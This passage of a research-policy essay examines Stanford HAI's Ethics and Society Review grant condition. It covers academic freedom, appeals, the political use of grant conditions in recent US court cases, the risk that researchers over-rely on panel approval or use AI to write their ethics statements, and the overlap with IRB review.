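Supporters of a grant condition can reply that its influence doesn't end with the grant. Universities train many of the people companies later hire, and a student who has helped write an ESR statement may ask the same questions in a company laboratory. Researchers may also ask them about their next project, whoever funds it. Stanford HAI describes the panel's comments as coaching that teaches teams to notice risks they have missed.

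The history of review boards gives this argument some support, since most of the largest research institutions came to review all their human-subjects research, whoever funded it. But the federal form encouraged this, and the institutions already had boards, staff and procedures they could use for the additional studies, whereas a university without an ESR would have to create one.

There is little direct evidence that the ESR has a similar effect. Most of the researchers interviewed after the first year said it had broadened their thinking, but nobody appears to have checked whether the effect lasted. The ESR could start by using its own files to compare first-time and second-time applicants in the same year. If the coaching works, second-time applicants should identify more of the risks that panelists consider important and propose stronger measures against them. The comparison should be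 within a year because the instructions have improved since 2020, which may have improved everyone's statements.

A harder test is whether the ESR changes work for which nobody requires a statement. Evaluators could compare researchers who had gone through the ESR with similar researchers who had not, checking their later proposals to other funders and the resulting papers for differences in data or methods, not just wording. They could also keep track of former students who join companies and ask whether they had ever changed, delayed or refused a project because of a risk to society. These accounts would be difficult to verify, but colleagues could confirm some of them. If former ESR participants behaved no differently from their peers, the condition would have to be justified by its effect on the projects it reviews directly.

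## What new problems can a grant condition create?

A grant condition may do harm even if it improves the projects it covers. It gives reviewers power over other people's research, and their approval can make a project look safer than it is. A second review also takes time and can leave people unsure who is responsible for a risk.

### Academic freedom

The AAUP accepted in 2000 that a funder may attach conditions to its money, but later became more critical of how review boards use their power. In its *Research on Human Subjects* (2006), a committee of professors objected that board members judge a colleague's research, including its importance, for themselves and can forbid it if they think the risks are too great. One board told a white doctoral student not to interview Black doctoral students about their career expectations, because the interviews might traumatize the Black students.

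In 2013 the AAUP argued that boards should not consider even damage to a subject's reputation, since this depends on what other people will think and do long afterward. For a similar reason, it argued that boards should not consider long-range effects. It wrote that "the future is a big country" and that a board member's beliefs about it may be entirely idiosyncratic.

The ESR asks its panelists to make the kind of judgment that the AAUP wants boards to avoid. Suppose economists propose to use a language model to sort millions of job advertisements for a study of whether immigration lowers wages. One panelist may fear that finding a drop in wages would encourage hostility toward immigrants, and another that finding no drop would help employers justify low pay. If the panel asked the economists to reduce these risks, they might soften a true finding.

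The objection is much weaker when researchers are building a tool. A team that has to test its diagnostic model on patients with dark skin is still free to investigate and express its ideas. A funder could therefore let the panel ask for changes to a system's design, testing and release, but not to a study's question or conclusions. This boundary would be hard to draw for research like the Stanford study of faces and sexual orientation, which both reported a finding and showed how to build a tool.

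Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers are free to seek money elsewhere. This is a good answer while only one institute runs the scheme, but they acknowledge they would have to reconsider it if the practice spread. The AAUP observed that a board's rejection may end a federally supported project because other money is scarce. More recently, University of California researchers who had lost federal grants declared that no alternative funding was readily available. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit accepted that these researchers faced a substantial risk of financial harm.

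The danger depends on how uniform the reviews are as well as how common they are. Suppose four funders could support a controversial project, and each has a panel with a 50% chance of refusing it. If the panels decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is one in 16. If the funders share a single panel, the chance is one in two. Separate panels therefore protect unpopular research much better. But the freedom to go elsewhere, on which Bernstein and colleagues rely, also lets a team with a dangerous project try to get around the condition by applying to one funder after another. A single panel may be justified for a narrow class of very dangerous work, such as making pathogens more transmissible. Separate panels seem better where people disagree about whether an effect is harmful.

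A count of rejections would also miss research that nobody proposed. The AAUP cites several accounts of social scientists who gave up projects because of review boards, but admits it is unclear how to measure the loss. It notes that many researchers have thanked their boards for helping them think through moral problems. The ESR supported all 41 proposals in its first year, but nobody knows whether other researchers avoided a topic because they expected trouble.

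### Who decides, and who can appeal

Bernstein and colleagues want a panel of respected faculty from across the campus to judge proposals, guided by published principles. They concede they have no settled rule for how much mitigation is enough, so an applicant's experience could depend on whether the proposal goes to the panelist who wanted several vetoes or to a more lenient colleague.

Researchers who had been through the review were divided over whether the panel should have the power to reject proposals. Most survey respondents supported the idea, and nobody disagreed more than slightly. Some interviewees wanted discussion first, and would allow rejection only after a set point in the process and only if a team was unwilling to engage with the panel's advice.

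One engineer feared that funders would combine scientific merit and social good into a single score. That fear now looks reasonable, because HAI lists the ESR's recommendations among the selection criteria for its seed grants. Another engineer argued that research with worrying implications may need more study, since somebody is likely to develop the technology anyway. An earth scientist, by contrast, argued that a panel with the power to decide would protect both investigators and the public, because investigators are often unqualified to weigh the harms and benefits of their own work.

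If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides. This gives applicants somebody else to persuade, but HAI's leaders are not independent, because they are responsible for the institute's reputation and may prefer to avoid a controversial project.

The AAUP has proposed a more independent way to appeal review boards' decisions. It examined 28 responses, mostly from scholarly associations, to a federal plan to revise the Common Rule. Every respondent that discussed appeals wanted universities to provide them. Under the AAUP's proposal, a researcher could complain to the faculty grievance committee, which already hears charges that a university has violated academic freedom. The committee could uphold the board's decision, ask the board to reconsider, send the project to another board or overturn the decision.

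Such a committee could do less about a grant decision, because nobody is entitled to a grant. It could still find that the panel had treated an applicant unfairly and send the proposal to different panelists. Applicants would need the panel's reasons in writing to appeal, and the ESR's comments already provide some of them.

The panel includes no one from outside the university. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community stakeholders an "obvious limitation". A warehouse worker may know better than an engineering professor how a manager would use a stress sensor. Paying a few workers or patients to join the panel would bring in some of this knowledge, although they could not speak for everyone affected. A panel made up only of professors has a good claim to question and advise their colleagues, but a much weaker claim to forbid research on society's behalf.

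### Political use of grant conditions

A government can use conditions on research money to advance any of its own aims. Recent events in the United States show how much influence these conditions can give a government, and where courts have begun to limit that influence.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). That April, NSF, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Endowment for the Humanities sent form letters ending research grants at the University of California. According to the Ninth Circuit, NSF used keyword searches to choose which grants to end, and the results strongly suggest that it searched for words such as "equity" and "justice". One environmental project that lost its grant was about ways to reduce the health risks of wildfire smoke in low-income communities and communities of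 color.

In August 2025 the president issued a broader order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). Under the order, political appointees review grants before agencies award them and again each year. Where applicable, new grants must advance the president's policy priorities. They may not support racial preferences, illegal immigration or the promotion of "anti-American values", among other things. Peer reviewers may advise the appointees, who must use their own judgment. Agencies must also try to change the terms of existing grants so that they can end any that no longer match their priorities.

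The order's stated purpose is to make officials accountable for how they spend public money. Critics see it as a threat to scientific judgment. *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants* (Seger, 2025), an article for FASEB's members, called it the latest attempt to subvert peer review.

#### The argument that equity is political too

The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the California dispute, argues that every administration favors some viewpoints when it chooses among competing projects. Its example is President Biden's policy of favoring grants that advanced equity and racial justice. On this view, equity criteria were political from the start, and a newly elected government may stop paying for projects that promote equity.

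Trump's order criticizes NSF for funding what it calls AI-powered "censorship tools" for social media. Supporters of such tools might describe them as a defense against misinformation. Both sides would claim to be protecting society from harm, so a question about social harm on a grant form would not settle the dispute.

The argument also has some force against the ESR. Its 2021 prompt lists Black and LGBTQ+ people as examples of marginalized groups that may be especially vulnerable. Someone who believes that research policy should ignore group identity could fairly call this a political choice. How often a diagnostic model fails for people with dark skin is a factual question, but deciding which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept requires political judgment. A funder could make the condition less partisan, though not neutral, by asking which users a system serves worst,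 whether they are racial minorities, rural patients or members of a religion.

#### What the courts have decided

In August 2025, in its first major decision on NIH's grant cuts, the Supreme Court let the cuts go ahead while the case continued. A trial judge had blocked them as "breathtakingly arbitrary and capricious", according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote, with the other justices split four to four. She concluded that claims over canceled grants belonged in a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims, but that the trial judge could rule on the NIH policy behind the cancellations.

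In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to California researchers who complained that agencies had ended their grants by form letter without a specific explanation, and held that the trial court probably had no power to hear their claim. But it upheld a temporary order restoring the grants that agencies had ended because of DEI. The judges reasoned that the government may decide what a grant program is for, but probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech if it cancels grants within a program to suppress a viewpoint.

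Other judges have ruled against the government. The Free Speech Center reports that a judge found viewpoint discrimination in the mass termination of humanities grants. A judge in Massachusetts ruled that agencies may not cancel existing grants solely because their priorities have changed, though they may set new priorities for future grants, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Judge rules administration cannot cancel grants based on policy changes* (2026). On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the California case, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). This left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but did not mean the justices agreed with it.

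The closest precedent for a condition about harm to society is probably a 1998 Supreme Court case that the Ninth Circuit discussed. Congress had told the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency and respect" when judging applications. The Court upheld this rule as written but left room for a challenge by an artist who could show that officials had refused a grant to punish a viewpoint. By analogy, NSF could probably ask every applicant about risks to society, but it could not use the answers to punish opinions that officials disliked.

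Such a motive can be hard to prove. In a later ruling, Rita Lin, the trial judge in the California case, found that the Department of Transportation had discriminated by viewpoint, having explicitly cited DEI as its reason for canceling grants. She rejected the same claim about NIH and Defense Department grants because those agencies had not explicitly cited DEI, according to Science (2026). An official who refused a project because of an unspecified "risk to society" might therefore be harder to challenge than one who named an ideology. A vague condition is especially open to abuse, so a public funder should define the harms it covers and give specific reasons for each refusal.

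The wording of the condition also affects how easily a funder can defend it. The Ninth Circuit called DEI terms "inherently directional", meaning that they express a viewpoint and not just a topic. That reasoning helped the researchers, but others could use it against a public funder that required applicants to support equity. A requirement to report a system's error rate for each group would be easier to defend.

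The First Amendment restrains government bodies, including public universities, but not private universities such as Stanford. If the ESR panel treated an applicant's views unfairly, the applicant would have to rely mainly on Stanford's own rules. A private panel is harder for a government to control, but its members bring their own values and voters cannot replace them.

### Approval that looks like a guarantee

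A panel can approve a project without noticing its worst danger. Bernstein and colleagues imagine that the ESR approves an algorithm for triaging patients that later turns out to be racially biased. They expect the public to criticize both the project and the ESR, and suggest that the ESR might then publish a short statement acknowledging the problem and consider how to improve.

One medical researcher wanted the ESR to be more accountable. The researcher told the evaluators that an IRB would be in serious trouble if it approved too many harmful experiments, but that the ESR did not seem to face any such consequences. For that reason, the researcher was unsure how much authority the ESR should have over funding.

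The ESR's support means that the panel found a project's plans for reducing risks adequate, not that it certified the project as safe. Outsiders may not notice the difference, and researchers have a reason to blur it. Kosinski and Wang publicly cited their review board's approval of the study of faces and sexual orientation, although the board was not supposed to consider how governments might later use the results.

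Even a review that catches serious flaws can do more harm than good if people rely too much on its approval. Suppose that ten of 100 medical AI projects have a serious flaw. Without an ethics panel, hospitals test every system and catch seven of the ten, so three flawed systems reach patients. Now suppose that a panel catches six of the ten before the research starts. If hospitals keep testing as carefully as before, only about one flawed system will reach patients. But if they trust the panel's approval and stop testing, all four remaining flawed systems will reach patients, one more than without the panel.

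Punishing panelists for harms they miss, but not for useful research they prevent, could make them too cautious. The AAUP blames some of the review boards' overreach on a similar pressure, administrators' fear of lawsuits. It would be better for the ESR to publish each team's commitments, list what the panel did not examine and investigate serious failures openly. If hospital managers read that nobody had tested a model on children, for example, they would know what they still had to check.

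### Statements written to pass

Compulsory reviews can become a routine in which researchers learn to give the expected answers. Grohmann (2025) reports in *EthicAlly* that critics of ethics committees have long complained of a "tick box exercise". One social scientist who asked the ESR for more help also warned that its statements could become "template-y". Bernstein and colleagues noticed that many researchers who wanted more guidance had not spent time on the existing material. Some researchers will probably just copy the sample answers.

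AI makes it easy to write an ethics statement that does not look copied. Grohmann, who heads an Austrian research ethics committee, built a prototype to help social scientists prepare for ethics review. The user enters a research proposal, and within 30 to 60 seconds a language model identifies ethical problems, rates the risk from 1 to 5 and suggests improvements. Grohmann intends the tool for researchers who lack training or support, and wants people to keep making the final decisions. But a researcher could instead ask a general-purpose chatbot to write the whole statement.

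No one seems to have reliably counted how many ethics statements AI has written, or studied whether they lead to safer research. Grohmann's prototype shows that the technology works, but it doesn't show how widely researchers use it. The evidence that statements can be superficial comes from earlier cases, such as the British nanoscience grants.

An AI-written statement might well list more risks than a busy researcher would, but the research team could lose the benefit of working them out. One engineering team spent two hours imagining harmful uses of its technology. If a chatbot had written that team's statement, the panel might have received a longer list from people who had hardly thought about it. Grohmann cites a warning that committee members, too, may consider a proposal less deeply if they believe an AI system has already done the hard work.

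A ban on researchers' use of AI would be hard to enforce and would deprive them of useful advice. A short meeting would be a better check, because the panel could ask who will carry out each commitment and what the team will do if a test goes badly. Bernstein and colleagues have suggested replacing some written replies with meetings to make the process less antagonistic. Meetings take more of the panel's time, so a large funder might have to reserve them for the riskier projects. Researchers could still use AI to look for risks they had missed after making their own list.

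### Overlap and gaps between the two reviews

In the ESR's first year, 14 of the 35 seed-grant statements discussed matters that belong to an IRB, such as consent and data security. Panelists added to the confusion by often asking about consent or privacy when applicants had left these subjects out. One researcher said that the exchange with the panel "felt very IRB to me" and seemed somewhat redundant.

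Most AI research at Stanford does not go through an IRB, and Bernstein and colleagues do not report how many of the projects behind these 14 statements did. The statements are therefore not evidence that two committees reviewed the same risk in all 14 cases. If no IRB reviewed a project, the ESR may have been the only body to consider the people whose data the project used.

Where the two bodies' reviews overlap, they may give conflicting advice as well as create extra paperwork. An IRB might want a medical team to delete race from its data to make patients harder to identify, while the ESR panel might want the team to report the model's accuracy for each racial group. The team could perhaps keep the race data in a separate, protected file, but someone would have to make sure that both bodies accepted this.

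Efforts to remove the overlap between the two reviews can leave some issues unreviewed. The ESR later told applicants to leave out anything that an IRB should consider. The researchers on the face project might therefore leave out the privacy of the people in the photographs, even though the IRB would probably never review the project. Both bodies would have followed their rules, but neither would have asked whether those people might object. They could overlook the teacher in a classroom trial in the same way.

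A second review may also make reviewers less careful. A panelist who assumes an IRB has checked the data security may skip that part of a proposal, while a board member may ignore possible stigma because the ESR deals with harm to groups. This seems plausible, but nobody appears to have studied whether it happens.

The Wisconsin board in the monkey-liver case let others handle the risk of infection only after making sure they knew about it. The ESR could likewise ask applicants whether an IRB is reviewing their project, and keep responsibility for any risk that no other body has agreed to examine. This would bring back some overlap between reviews, but that is a smaller problem than a serious risk going unreviewed.
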